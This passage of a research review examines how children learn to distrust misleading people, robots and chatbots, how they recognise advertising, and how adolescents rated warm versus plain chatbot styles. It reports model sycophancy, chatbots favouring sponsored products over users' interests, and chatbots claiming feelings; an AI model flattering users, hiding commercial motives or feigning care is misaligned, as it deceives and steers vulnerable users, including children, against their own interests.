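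It's also unclear whether the problem is shrinking. In the stance test, more capable models were less sycophantic, but earlier research found that larger models were more sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that average sycophancy scores for Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend.

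Simple instructions can substantially reduce sycophancy. Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng's team made a model more critical by having it begin its answer with "wait a minute". Pulipaka and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, and its failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%. But models with that instruction also became colder and more likely to ignore the feelings users had shared.

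## How children learn to distrust a misleading person, robot or chatbot

No published experiment appears to have compared how well children and adults notice manipulation by a language-model chatbot, so the common claim that children are worse at it is an inference, though a plausible one. Even general user studies of AI have mostly recruited adults, according to *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025).

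The missing experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could give a ten-year-old and a forty-year-old the same chatbot with the same hidden goal, then ask each whether it had been trying to influence them, and toward what. But the researchers would be manipulating children. Unlike adults, children need a parent to consent for them, and a young child may not understand the explanation at the end and may go home still believing what the chatbot said. An experiment on children would therefore need even tighter limits than the experiments on adults had.

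Ethics boards do allow mild deception. In a British experiment described below, robots gave children wrong answers about the lengths of lines, and the researchers explained the trick afterwards. A study in which a chatbot nudged children towards one sticker over another would probably be acceptable too. But it would test whether children notice steering in a trivial matter, which may not predict what happens when a trusted companion steers them.

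The best evidence on how children come to distrust a source comes from older experiments in which a person or a robot misled them. Newer work on chatbots addresses related questions. In the student project *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, Bakhtiari and Girouard ask whether children recognise a chatbot's mistakes. An Australian pilot is introducing primary-school children to sycophancy, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Enhancing primary years AI literacy and ethics with a voice AI chatbot* (2026). In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents rated two styles of chatbot, but their ratings measure what they like rather than what they notice.

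### Remembering who was wrong

Selective trust is a child's preference for some sources of information over others. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Two adults name things the child already knows. One calls a ball a ball. The other calls it a dog, and gets the rest wrong too.
2. The child sees two unfamiliar objects. Each adult points to a different one and calls it a "toma".
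3. An experimenter asks the child which object is the toma.

When a previously accurate adult and an inaccurate one choose different objects, preschoolers pick the accurate adult's object more often than the roughly 50% expected by chance. By age three, children can say which adult was reliable, and from four they favour better-informed people fairly consistently. They also consider what a person is good at, choosing a strong helper for a task that needs strength and a knowledgeable one for a question of fact.

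Five-year-olds can use what they learn about a person's reliability to judge what she told them earlier. Schütte and colleagues had 42 five-year-olds listen to two women disagree about which object was a "mido", and only then showed them which woman got names wrong. When the experimenter asked for the mido, 69% chose the object that the reliable woman had pointed to, and over half of those children gave her reliability as their reason. If children hear the mistakes first, such as someone calling a ball a dog, they may be so jarred that they pay less attention to that person and fail to learn the new word from them. Inattention can't explain the result here, because the children had no reason to ignore either woman when they heard the word.

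Five-year-olds can therefore correct something they learned from a bad source. In this case, they corrected one word they had learned a few minutes earlier from a woman who then got everything wrong. A child who discovers that a chatbot has misled them would have to reconsider weeks of conversation.

Young children also rely on how sure a speaker sounds. *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?* describes earlier research in which they preferred to learn from a confident person rather than a hesitant one. Adults do this too, but Tenney and colleagues (2011) found that adults found people less credible when their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, while five- and six-year-olds did not. This is one of the few direct comparisons between children and adults that is relevant to chatbots, which can sound equally sure of true and false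 statements.

### Suspecting a motive

Children take longer to learn to cope with a deceiver, who knows the truth but says something else, than with someone who gets names wrong and may just be ignorant.

Young children find it hard to distrust a misleading person partly because they have a strong tendency to believe what people say. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* describes an experiment by Jaswal and colleagues (2010) in which three-year-olds searched for a hidden sticker. An adult told some of them the wrong place, and for others put an arrow on the wrong place. Both groups looked in the wrong place at first. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look elsewhere, but those who heard the false claim kept believing it.

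The experiment may show that three-year-olds have a special trust in speech, which is the obvious reading. The paper that describes it also suggests that a child who has never seen an arrow used this way may go on trusting the adult and decide that the arrow marks the empty spot. If so, the children who found the sticker had only learned a new signal and hadn't become suspicious of anybody, and the youngest children would seem even more trusting.

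Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found that children develop the components of distrust at different ages. Three-year-olds already preferred advice from a kind speaker to advice from a mean one. At about four, children began to understand that what a known liar told them was false. They also began to recognise a lie from someone who wanted to trick them, and got better at this over the next two years.

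Those children had been told what the speaker was like, but in an experiment by Vanderbilt and colleagues (2011), summarised in *Would a robot trust you?*, children had to work it out for themselves. Ninety children aged three to five watched a video of an adult advising another adult about which of two boxes held a sticker. Helpers pointed to the right box and trickers to the wrong one. The same person then advised the child. Only the five-year-olds distinguished the helpers from the trickers.

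The tricker's task shows why a motive is harder to track than an error. A child can remember an error just by connecting a person with a mistake that everyone could see. To understand the tricker, the child has to keep in mind where the sticker really is, that the tricker knows this, and that the tricker wants someone to think it's in the other box. This requires false-belief understanding, which means knowing that a person can believe something untrue, and most children acquire it at around four. The child also needs some self-control to keep from reaching for the box that an adult has just pointed to.

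The evidence for these two explanations is mostly correlational. *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier findings that false-belief understanding matters more to selective trust than general self-control does, at least in some cultures. In the paper's own experiment, the ability to switch between rules was linked to how readily some children trusted a partner again after being misled, so this ability may help children restore trust as well as withhold it.

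Children can also become suspicious before anyone has misled them, if they know what the other person stands to gain. Stengelin, Hepach and Haun (2020), in *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, tested 64 children aged four to eight in a village in northern Namibia. One child saw which of two balls contained sweets and gave a hint to a second child, who then chose a ball. In the cooperative version, the children won or lost together. In the competitive version, the child who gave the hint got the sweets if the second child chose wrongly. Children distrusted the hints more often when they were competing, as Western children do from about five.

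The experimenter helped the children a lot, though, by explaining who would win in each case and quizzing them on it before and during the game. A child talking to a shop's chatbot doesn't get this help.

### Three robots and a line

The most quoted evidence that machines influence children more easily than adults is *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018), which adapted an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. In Asch's experiment, participants look at a line and say which of three others is the same length. The right answer is obvious, but several actors answer first and often agree on a wrong one.

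Vollmer and colleagues assigned 60 adults to do the task alone, with three human actors, or with three robots. The robots were Naos, which are humanoid and 58 centimetres tall. They blinked, fidgeted and sometimes looked at the participant after answering. Each participant judged 18 sets of lines and always answered last. The actors or robots gave the right answer in 6 rounds, and in the other 12 they all gave the same wrong answer.

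Adults made more mistakes in those 12 rounds when they sat with people, and 83% of their wrong answers matched the actors'. Sitting with robots had no detectable effect on the adults.

The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school in the Plymouth area. The children who worked alone got 87% of their answers right and those who sat with the robots got 75%, according to the University of Plymouth. When the robots were wrong and a child also answered wrongly, the child gave the robots' answer 74% of the time. Each set had only two wrong lines, so a child making random mistakes would have matched the robots about half the time. The children did no worse in the rounds where the robots were right, so the robots were probably not just distracting them.

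This is good evidence that a group of robots can get some children to say something plainly false, but weaker evidence that children and adults differ. Each group had only about 20 people, and the researchers tested children and adults in separate experiments and reported no direct test of the difference. Children and adults may also have seen the robots differently. In Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018), Vollmer suggests that children were more likely to see such small robots as on their own level. No children did the task with human actors, so it's unclear whether they gave in to the robots more or less than they would have to other children.

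The experiment also measured what children said, not what they believed. Some may have seen the right answer and gone along with the robots anyway, perhaps because the adult in charge treated the robots as equals. Others may have thought that robots have better eyesight, and so failed to notice that the robots were wrong.

Sitting at this table is very different from using a chatbot on a phone. Asch's participants conformed far less when one member of the group disagreed with the rest, and people tend to resist a group when they can write their answers down in private. A child typing to a chatbot is alone with it and has no group to stand out from. The chatbot has other advantages, such as being able to argue, but this experiment didn't test them.

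### When children are the sceptics

Other experiments found that children were harder to mislead than adults. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) tested 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults with an online word game. In each of eight rounds, a partner on video (a woman or a Nao robot) said which of three made-up words named a strange object. The player then chose a word and found out whether it was right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each mistake, some partners admitted it, some admitted it and apologised, and some gloated, saying "ha ha I told you the wrong one."

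The table shows how many players still chose the partner's word as the mistakes added up. The ranges cover the six versions of the game, and random guessing would give about 33%.

| Partner's mistakes so far | Children who followed | Adults who followed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| Two | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| Three | 11–25% | 32–46% |

Children and adults differed most in how they responded to the woman who gloated. After she had misled them twice, 2 of 28 children still took her advice, compared with 15 of 28 adults. The adults had understood that she meant to mislead them, since they described the gloating partners as malicious, but they didn't act on that understanding.

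Flanagan and colleagues suggest that adults lose trust slowly because experience has taught them that few people are always right or always wrong. A simpler explanation is that the adults were paid online workers playing a children's game unsupervised, while each child had an experimenter on a video call reading out the results. The paper's title also makes the finding sound more specific to robots than it is. Six- and seven-year-olds lost more trust than adults did, but that comparison combines results for the robot and the human partner. Four- and five-year-olds fell in between and didn't differ reliably from either group.

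Younger preschoolers can be less trusting of an inaccurate robot than of an inaccurate person. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, Li and Yow (2024) showed 120 Singaporean children aged three to five either a robot or a human who named familiar objects correctly or incorrectly. Children of all these ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate human. When the informant was inaccurate, the older children still treated the robot and the human alike, but the younger ones were more willing to learn a new word from the human (Asia Research News, *Robots versus humans*).

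*Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study of three- to six-year-olds that seems to have found the opposite. Both findings can be true, because the children in that study had to choose between a robot and a human who contradicted each other, while each child in Li and Yow's experiment met only one speaker.

Children don't always become more sceptical of machines as they get older. Di Dio and colleagues had 94 Italian children aged three to nine guess which box hid a doll, after a human or a robot had guessed first. The partner guessed correctly until the child began to follow, then wrongly until the child stopped, then correctly again. Overall, children treated the two partners much the same, though three-year-olds slightly favoured the human and seven-year-olds the robot. Older children are less inclined to think of a robot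 as a person, but they may trust what it tells them more, as they might trust a calculator.

How adults describe a machine also affects whether children trust it. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed children aged six to nine several robots that were identical apart from their colour. On questions of fact, the children trusted a robot described as able to think and remember over one described as able to feel happy, sad or loving. They had no such preference in a social situation. From about seven or eight, they increasingly judged robots by the kind of mind each was said to have. Companies present many chatbots as both clever and caring, so judging them this way may give a child little reason to be wary.

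*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* found that Generation Z adults rated answers that appeared to come from a language model as less accurate, and the system as less trustworthy, than older adults did. The study's explanation is that people who grow up with such systems hear more about their faults. If that's right, a teenager who uses chatbots daily could be warier than a parent who rarely uses them, at least about mistakes.

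### Spotting an AI's mistakes

Children can spot generative AI's mistakes when they are easy to see. In *AI just keeps guessing*, Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025) watched 21 children aged 6 to 11 solve puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which researchers created to test AI. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the player has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

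After solving a puzzle themselves, the children could ask GPT-4o to try it. They expected it to succeed. Six-year-old Mara said this was "because AI kind of knows everything". When it filled in the wrong squares, her group burst out laughing, and a nine-year-old called the answer "very very wrong". Even children who couldn't yet read fluently saw the mistakes. After watching it fail nine puzzles, an eight-year-old predicted that it might solve the next one "faster but incorrectly".

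The mistake was easier for these children to notice because they already knew the right answer, it was in bright colours, and they were working in groups with adults who encouraged them to evaluate the AI. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones would make fewer obvious mistakes.

Mistakes in text are harder to notice. Dangol and colleagues cite earlier research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars caught ChatGPT's errors on those subjects. Children tended to trust it too much on unfamiliar subjects. Middle-school students believed a wrong answer to a multiplication problem because ChatGPT set out the steps neatly, and they accepted an invented list of scientific papers because the titles and dates looked right. In one American classroom, eighth-graders researching prophets copied down an AI-generated statement that Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts.

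The students could have caught that last error without expert knowledge. They were presumably looking for something to write down rather than checking whether it made sense, which adults do too.

Children also disagree with adults about what makes a chatbot trustworthy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 pupils, from second grade to the end of high school, built their own chatbots. They set sliders from 1 to 3 for traits such as how confident the chatbot sounded and how openly it explained its limits. Confidence averaged 2.68 among the elementary pupils, 2.62 at ages 10 to 13 and 2.29 at ages 14 to 18. Openness about limits averaged highest in the oldest group, at 2.59, compared with 2.18 and 2.28 in the younger two groups.

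The 10- to 13-year-olds made 34 chatbots for hobbies or fun, and told 10 of them to give false or nonsensical answers. One pupil had built a truthful chatbot and one that gave false answers, and considered both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well."

It makes some sense to trust a chatbot for doing what it's meant to do, since people call a car trustworthy if it does its job. But this is risky with someone else's chatbot, because one that reliably steers customers to expensive headphones is also doing what it's meant to do. Unlike the pupil who built the false chatbot, a customer wouldn't know the chatbot's purpose.

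Another pupil's experience shows how hard it is to check a chatbot from the outside. The software secretly replaced some replies with plausible falsehoods whenever a pupil's instructions were too vague. This pupil noticed the errors and added a rule that the chatbot must double-check its facts. "And that helped a lot," the pupil said, pointing to the chatbot's displayed reasoning, which mentioned double-checking. But the errors may instead have stopped because the clearer instructions kept the software from replacing replies.

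Ozturk and colleagues treat the age differences as exploratory. The youngest pupils attended a summer school, the middle group a two-day camp and the oldest an online course, so almost everything about the lessons varied with age.

### Why a good record doesn't reveal a hidden goal

Trusting whoever has been right before is a sensible rule that protects a four-year-old from someone who calls a ball a dog, but it works much less well with a chatbot.

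In the standard experiment, the unreliable speaker is wrong every time. If a chatbot instead answered 95% of a child's homework questions correctly, a child who checked ten answers would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of finding no mistakes.

Children would also have to know how to check a chatbot's answers. In the experiments, they either knew the right names already or found out at once whether an answer was correct. A child usually asks a chatbot about something they don't know, and gets no signal when the reply is false. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, even university students failed to learn that an assistant was always wrong unless they saw the correct answers. The standard experiment also includes a second speaker who disagrees, which a child alone with a chatbot doesn't have.

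Children can't always detect manipulation by checking whether a chatbot's answers are correct. If two chatbots both get 95% of homework questions right, but one also has instructions to promote a brand of trainers, any pattern of right and wrong homework answers is equally likely to come from either. A child could check a thousand answers and be no closer to knowing which chatbot had the hidden goal. The advice about trainers might also contain no false statements, so even a perfect fact-checker could miss the manipulation.

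Accurate information can help someone with bad intentions gain a child's trust. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* tested whether strangers could persuade children aged three to six to leave with them. Most of the five- and six-year-olds refused when the stranger's information was wrong. Accuracy made a significant difference to whether children trusted the stranger, which is worrying because a real abductor could get the details right.

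Apologising may also help a chatbot keep children's trust after it makes mistakes. In Flanagan and colleagues' word game, six- and seven-year-olds were more forgiving of a robot that apologised for its mistakes than of a woman who gave the same apology. The researchers suggest that children take a human apology as mere politeness but a robot's as sincere. Chatbots readily apologise when users correct them, but can then repeat the same mistake.

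A better defence would be to ask what the speaker stands to gain. The Namibian children did this when an adult had explained the stakes, but nobody tells a user about a hidden goal. Recognising that a friendly message is meant to sell something is another skill children have to learn.

Encountering errors might make children check more. In Scientific American, the researcher Evan Orticio argues that "oversanitizing" what children see may be a mistake, because they need to see some falsehoods to learn to tell them from truths. Judith Danovitch, a psychologist who wasn't involved in the research, calls the work a great starting point but wants more evidence. By the same reasoning, children would get less practice at doubting chatbots as chatbots become more accurate.

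## Advertising that children do not recognise

Advertising to children is the closest precedent that researchers have measured for a chatbot with something to sell them, because an advertiser can tell the truth about a product and still have a motive that children need to notice.

Much of the research on how children deal with advertising relies on the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. Persuasion knowledge is what a person knows about when, why and how others try to influence them. Suppose a ten-year-old is watching a YouTuber cook fish sticks. In outline, the model has three steps:

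1. The child recognises the attempt by noticing that the video contains advertising.
2. The child infers its aim, which is to get families to buy that brand of fish sticks.
3. The child chooses a response, such as discounting the praise, skipping the video or asking for fish sticks anyway.

A person can understand that an advertisement is trying to persuade them and still want the product. But a child who doesn't recognise the attempt has no reason to look for its aim.

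### What children understand at each age

Most children can tell a television commercial from the programme around it by about the age of five. At around eight, they grasp that advertisements are meant to get people to buy something, according to *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report for the Center for Digital Democracy, an American advocacy group. Between 10 and 12, they begin to understand tactics such as celebrity endorsement.

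Persuasive intent is harder for children to grasp than selling intent. Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2020), in *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, define understanding it as knowing that an advertiser wants to change what people think and feel about a product. They say this understanding develops later than an understanding of selling, and suspect that some children aged 8 to 12 don't fully have it. Feijoo and Sádaba (2022), in *When Ads Become Invisible*, give about eight as the traditional estimate for when it begins. The format probably matters as much as the age. An eight-year-old who understands a television commercial may still miss the selling in an influencer's video, where no break shows when it starts.

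### Having the knowledge and using it

A nine-year-old may be able to explain that advertisements try to sell things, yet watch a sponsored video without thinking of this. Feijoo and Sádaba distinguish between having advertising knowledge and activating it at the moment of exposure. An entertaining video or game takes up attention that the child would need to stop and think. Boerman and van Reijmersdal add that children aged 8 to 12 often need an outside cue to recall what they know.

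Feijoo and Sádaba's interviews show which cues children use to recognise advertising. In 2019 they interviewed one child aged 10 to 14 in each of 20 homes in Santiago, Chile. The children generally knew that advertising tries to make people want products. They then watched a two-minute video of 17 examples from mobile phones, including advertisements in games, text messages and unlabelled commercial posts by influencers.

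The children recognised the standard advertisements, mainly by their format, but not those without a marker. One girl said that a picture of an influencer in a Nike T-shirt was "simply a normal photo, like me wearing clothes". Only five of the 20, all aged 13 or 14, noticed that influencers have commercial relationships with brands, and the practice didn't bother them. A younger boy trusted advertisements because he thought companies probably couldn't show bad ones.

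The study included only twenty children, half of them from well-off families, so it can't show how common this is. The researchers also didn't give the parents the same test, and many adults might have missed the T-shirt too. The parents weren't worried about advertising. Some found it reassuring that the advertisements matched their children's hobbies, although that match presumably makes a child more likely to want the product.

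### A ten-second notice before a video

Boerman and van Reijmersdal tested whether a disclosure could provide the missing cue. At three Dutch schools, 112 children aged 8 to 12 watched a three-and-a-half-minute version of a real video by a YouTuber with more than two million followers. In the video, he decides to eat more healthily, cooks fish sticks with his girlfriend and mentions the fish stick brand three times. About half of the children, chosen at random, first saw ten seconds of large white text on a black screen stating that the brand was paying him to advertise.

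Afterwards, 79% of the children who had seen the notice remembered a screen of text, but only 28 out of 58 (48%) could say what it was about. The table shows those children separately. All scores except brand recall run from 1 to 6, where 3 means "no, maybe" and 4 means "yes, maybe". A dagger marks a result that differs significantly from those of both other groups.

| | No notice | Saw notice, didn't recall it | Saw notice and recalled it |
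|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised advertising | 3.55 | 4.08 | 5.13† |
| Understood selling intent | 2.66 | 2.94 | 3.92† |
| Understood persuasive intent | 3.31 | 3.44 | 4.46† |
| Remembered the brand | 56% | 67% | 93%† |
| Liked the brand | 4.45 | 4.30 | 4.46 |
| Wanted fish sticks for dinner | 3.54 | 3.23 | 3.39 |

The notice worked well for the children who recalled it, but even they only somewhat agreed that the video was meant to sell fish sticks. This is partly because one of the questions asked whether the YouTuber wanted them to spend their own pocket money, which a child could reasonably doubt.

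Children were randomly assigned to see the notice or not, but the 28 who remembered it may have been more attentive or already known more about advertising. A fairer comparison is between all the children who were shown the notice and those who weren't. Judging by the averages in the table, the notice raised recognition by about one point, understanding of selling intent by about 0.75 and understanding of persuasive intent by about 0.6. These effects are smaller, but Boerman and van Reijmersdal found that they were still significant.

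The paper reports that the notice indirectly reduced children's desire for fish sticks, but the children who recalled it wanted them about as much as those who never saw it. Children who recalled the notice scored 1.24 points higher on understanding of selling intent, and each of those points was associated with 0.56 points less desire, a reduction of about 0.7 points. But a better understanding of persuasive intent was associated with slightly more desire, which offset about 0.5 points of that reduction. This last association wasn't statistically significant, but it helps explain why overall desire barely differed.

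Other studies of children are inconclusive. One that Boerman and van Reijmersdal cite found that understanding persuasive intent reduced children's desire for advertised products but understanding selling intent did not, the reverse of their own result. In research on influencers who promoted unhealthy food, children ate more of it after seeing a disclosure. Labels can evidently help children recognise advertising, but it is much less clear whether recognising it protects them from its influence, as with the adults who chose sponsored books from a chatbot.

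### When the seller feels like a friend

A child may also understand that a YouTuber is selling something and think no less of the product. Boerman and van Reijmersdal measured how attached the children felt to the YouTuber by asking, for example, whether they wanted to be like him and whether they would be sorry if he stopped making videos. Psychologists call this one-sided bond a parasocial relationship.

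Among children with a weak bond, the notice lowered their opinion of the brand by about one point because it helped them understand that the video was selling something. The drop was 0.63 points among children with a moderate bond and 0.06 points, effectively zero, among those with a strong one. The strength of the bond did not change the notice's effect on whether children wanted fish sticks or liked the video.

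This is weak evidence for the common idea that friendship makes a warning ineffective. The result was barely statistically significant, and about 60% of the children never or almost never watched this YouTuber. A "strong" bond in the analysis meant an average answer of "yes, maybe". A child who talks to a companion app every night could be far more attached, but the experiment can't show how that child would react to a sponsored suggestion.

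### Characters that ask for a purchase

In apps for younger children, a friendly character sometimes does the selling. For *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children* (2022), Radesky, Hiniker and colleagues studied 160 children aged 3 to 5 in the United States who had their own phone or tablet. Two adults played 133 of the children's most-used apps for 10 to 15 minutes each and recorded the dark patterns they found.

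A character or narrator encouraged purchases in 25 of the apps (19%). One in *Kick the Buddy* says, "Don't just stand there, buy something!" *Todo Math* shows a character with a large tear in its eye while prompting the child to sign up for a free trial. Some of these apps were very popular, so 66% of the children used at least one.

In 33 apps (25%), characters pressed the child to keep playing. When a player declines the next level in *My Talking Tom 2*, the cat asks, "Do you want to give up?" Companion apps respond similarly when a user says goodbye. Free apps had a median of three manipulative features, compared with one in paid apps. Children whose parents hadn't finished college encountered more manipulative features.

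Radesky and colleagues measured what the apps contained, not how children responded, so their study does not show whether the character's tear led to any subscriptions. But most of these children, aged three to five, were too young to understand what the character was trying to do.

These characters mostly had fixed lines, but companies have since released ones that can hold a conversation. Kopp describes a Coca-Cola campaign from late 2024 in which more than a million people in 43 markets talked to an AI Santa Claus, who made each of them a branded snow globe. The terms of use set a minimum age of 13, but Coca-Cola and Microsoft promoted the campaign with descriptions of giggling children. In May 2025 the game *Fortnite* added an AI-powered Darth Vader that players could talk to, and within hours they had got him to swear. A character that can converse can respond when a child hesitates,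 though neither example shows that talking characters sell more than scripted ones.

### The Center for Digital Democracy's report

Kopp's August 2026 report is the broadest account of how companies use AI to market to young people. The Center for Digital Democracy, which campaigns for privacy and digital rights, wants lawmakers to ban advertising aimed at children in AI systems. The report describes existing products and predicts how they will affect children, but the evidence for the two differs a great deal.

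The products include:

- Meta: since December 2025, the company has used people's interactions with its AI to personalise advertising across its apps, with no way to opt out.
- Snapchat: in April 2026, it introduced chat agents that brands operate and that appear among the user's other chats. The first came from the credit bureau Experian and steers users towards particular loans and credit cards. A light-grey "Ad" label is the only sign that the chat is advertising.
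- Fenty Beauty: its AI beauty adviser on WhatsApp should feel "like a text from a friend", in the brand's words, which the Center for Digital Democracy's *AI and Platform Companies Are Building an Unaccountable Persuasion Pipeline* (2026) quotes.
- Walmart: in late 2025, it began testing paid placements inside the replies of its shopping assistant, Sparky. Someone who asks for a good protein powder may get a recommendation for a brand that paid to appear there.

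Walmart's test is the most similar of these to the book experiment, because the payment affects the recommendation itself. None of the four is a product made specifically for children, and their existence doesn't show how many children have seen advertising in them.

The report's headline figure is that seven of nine companies are "confirmed or likely" to show advertisements in AI chats, use chats to target advertisements elsewhere, or both. This figure combines confirmed cases with likely ones, and two different practices, so it isn't a count of companies that advertise to children through chatbots.

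Like OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft limit the advertisements that minors see. Meta targets them only by age and location, and Microsoft doesn't personalise them in its Copilot assistant. Kopp reasonably objects that these protections depend on the company judging a user's age correctly. A 14-year-old who gave Meta a false birth year sees the same advertising as an adult. OpenAI could also show advertisements to a teenager who should see none if it misjudged their age.

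Kopp goes much further, predicting that a companion that has learned a teenager's insecurities over weeks of conversation could sell things more persuasively than any traditional advertisement. This is plausible, but Kopp acknowledges that it's unclear how far companion apps are adopting advertising and that the existing experiments on AI persuasion used only adults. Kopp also predicts that a whole generation will become more susceptible to commercial influence, but there is no direct evidence for this yet.

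Kopp also overstates existing research by claiming it "consistently shows" that disclosures stop protecting adolescents who feel close to an influencer or an "AI personality". One of the two studies cited for this is the Dutch experiment, which involved no AI and tested children aged 8 to 12. Their closeness to the influencer mattered only for their opinion of a fish stick brand.

### Signs of an advertisement that disappear in a chat

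Children may find advertising harder to recognise in chatbots than in videos, though this is an inference from research on videos. The children in the Chilean interviews relied on outward signs of advertising, and a paid recommendation inside a chatbot's reply can lack nearly all of them.

| Sign | Advertising on a phone | Paid recommendation in a chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Interrupts a song or game | Answers the child's own question |
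| Appearance | Has a banner, price or shopping-bag icon | Looks the same as help with homework |
| Way out | Often has a skip button | Offers nothing separate to skip |
| Wording | Repeats a slogan | Can be different every time |
| Audience | Is sometimes obviously for adults, as with cars or beer | Can match what the child has just said |

Current models seem to make such recommendations readily. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models handle conflicts between a user's interests and a company's. Most of the models favoured the company in many of these situations. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. The tests did not measure whether children or adults would notice the bias.

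Many children may not understand a label even if a company adds one. The Dutch notice filled the screen for ten seconds, and about half of the children still couldn't say what it was about. A small grey "Ad" would probably do worse. Labels may also be less effective when children have to interact. Boerman and van Reijmersdal cite two studies in which disclosures did not improve children's understanding of advergames (games that promote a brand), and suggest that playing may have left the children too little attention to think about advertising. A chat also demands attention, though a child can pause before replying.

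A child can ask a chatbot whether anyone is paying for its recommendation, which isn't possible with a video, but the child has to suspect something first. An honest answer would reveal the motive, but the company that earns money from the recommendation also writes the chatbot's instructions, so the answer may not be honest.

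## An experiment on warm and plain chatbot styles with 11- to 15-year-olds

A paid recommendation in a chat may have no banner or slogan to identify it as an advert, so a child's defence against it depends partly on how much they trust the chatbot. Pilyoung Kim, Yun Xie and Sujin Yang tested whether a warm conversational style increases that trust. In their experiment, reported in *I am here for you* in December 2025, 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, read two short chats between a student and an AI.

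### Two chats about a group project

In both chats, a student is upset because classmates ignored their ideas for a project, and the chatbot encourages them to raise it with the group. The researchers had GPT-4.5 write the chats, which are 175 and 179 words long. The warm chatbot talks like a close friend, while the plain one is polite, calls itself "AI" and mentions once that AI has no feelings.

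| Moment in the chat | Warm chatbot | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The student describes what happened | "Oh no, that must've really hurt!" | "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting" |
| The student feels unimportant or left out | "I care, and I'm always here to listen" | "Many students feel similarly in these situations" |
| The student decides to speak up | "I've got your back no matter what happens" | "That seems like a thoughtful decision" |

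Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, sort machines into four levels by how human they claim to be. A machine at level 0 makes no such claim. At level 1, it has some humanlike features but reminds users that it is a machine. At level 2, it says "I" and seems to have aims of its own, and at level 3, it claims to have feelings or a lasting self. The warm chatbot belongs at level 3 because it claims to care about the student, and the plain one belongs at level 1. Many everyday assistants are probably at level 2, which the experiment didn't test.

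The two chats differ in more than honesty. The plain chatbot never says "I", and it talks more about students in general than about the student it is chatting with. A chatbot could admit that it has no feelings and still sound much friendlier, so the experiment can't show whether adolescents disliked the admission or the stiff manner.

### What adolescents and parents preferred

Participants read the chats in random order. The children then picked the chatbot they would rather use, and the parents picked the one they would rather their child used.

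| Preference | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Plain chatbot | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out anyone who was unsure or wanted neither chatbot. Among the adolescents, 27 wanted neither, compared with about 35 who chose the plain one. With everyone included, about 60% of adolescents and half of parents preferred the warm chatbot.

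Parents were more cautious than their children, but the wording of the question may have exaggerated the gap. Adolescents chose between "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B". Parents saw the same names with descriptions that called the warm one a "best-friend" chatbot and the plain one an honest "helper". They could easily have taken the word "honest" as a hint to prefer the plain one.

Adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5. A dagger marks a significant difference in the main analysis.

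| Rating | Warm chatbot | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03† | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.38† | 3.77 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95† | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62† | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful, so a plainer style could make a chatbot seem less human without making it less useful. The data support this only weakly. The gap in helpfulness (0.41 points) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31), and it narrowly missed statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.082 where researchers usually require less than 0.05. The researchers repeated the analysis seven times, each time adjusting for one more factor, such as how often the adolescent used ChatGPT. Helpfulness and trust each differed significantly in four of the seven analyses. The differences in human-likeness, likeability and closeness remained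 significant in all seven.

### Who preferred the warm chatbot

Parents also reported on the adolescents' relationships, and the adolescents reported on their own stress and anxiety. On the scales used, 50 is the average for American children, and about two-thirds of them score between 40 and 60.

Adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the plain one (46.6 against 51.9), more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). Their relationships with other children were also worse than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally, but not significantly worse than those of adolescents who preferred the plain one. Depressive symptoms, which parents reported, didn't differ significantly.

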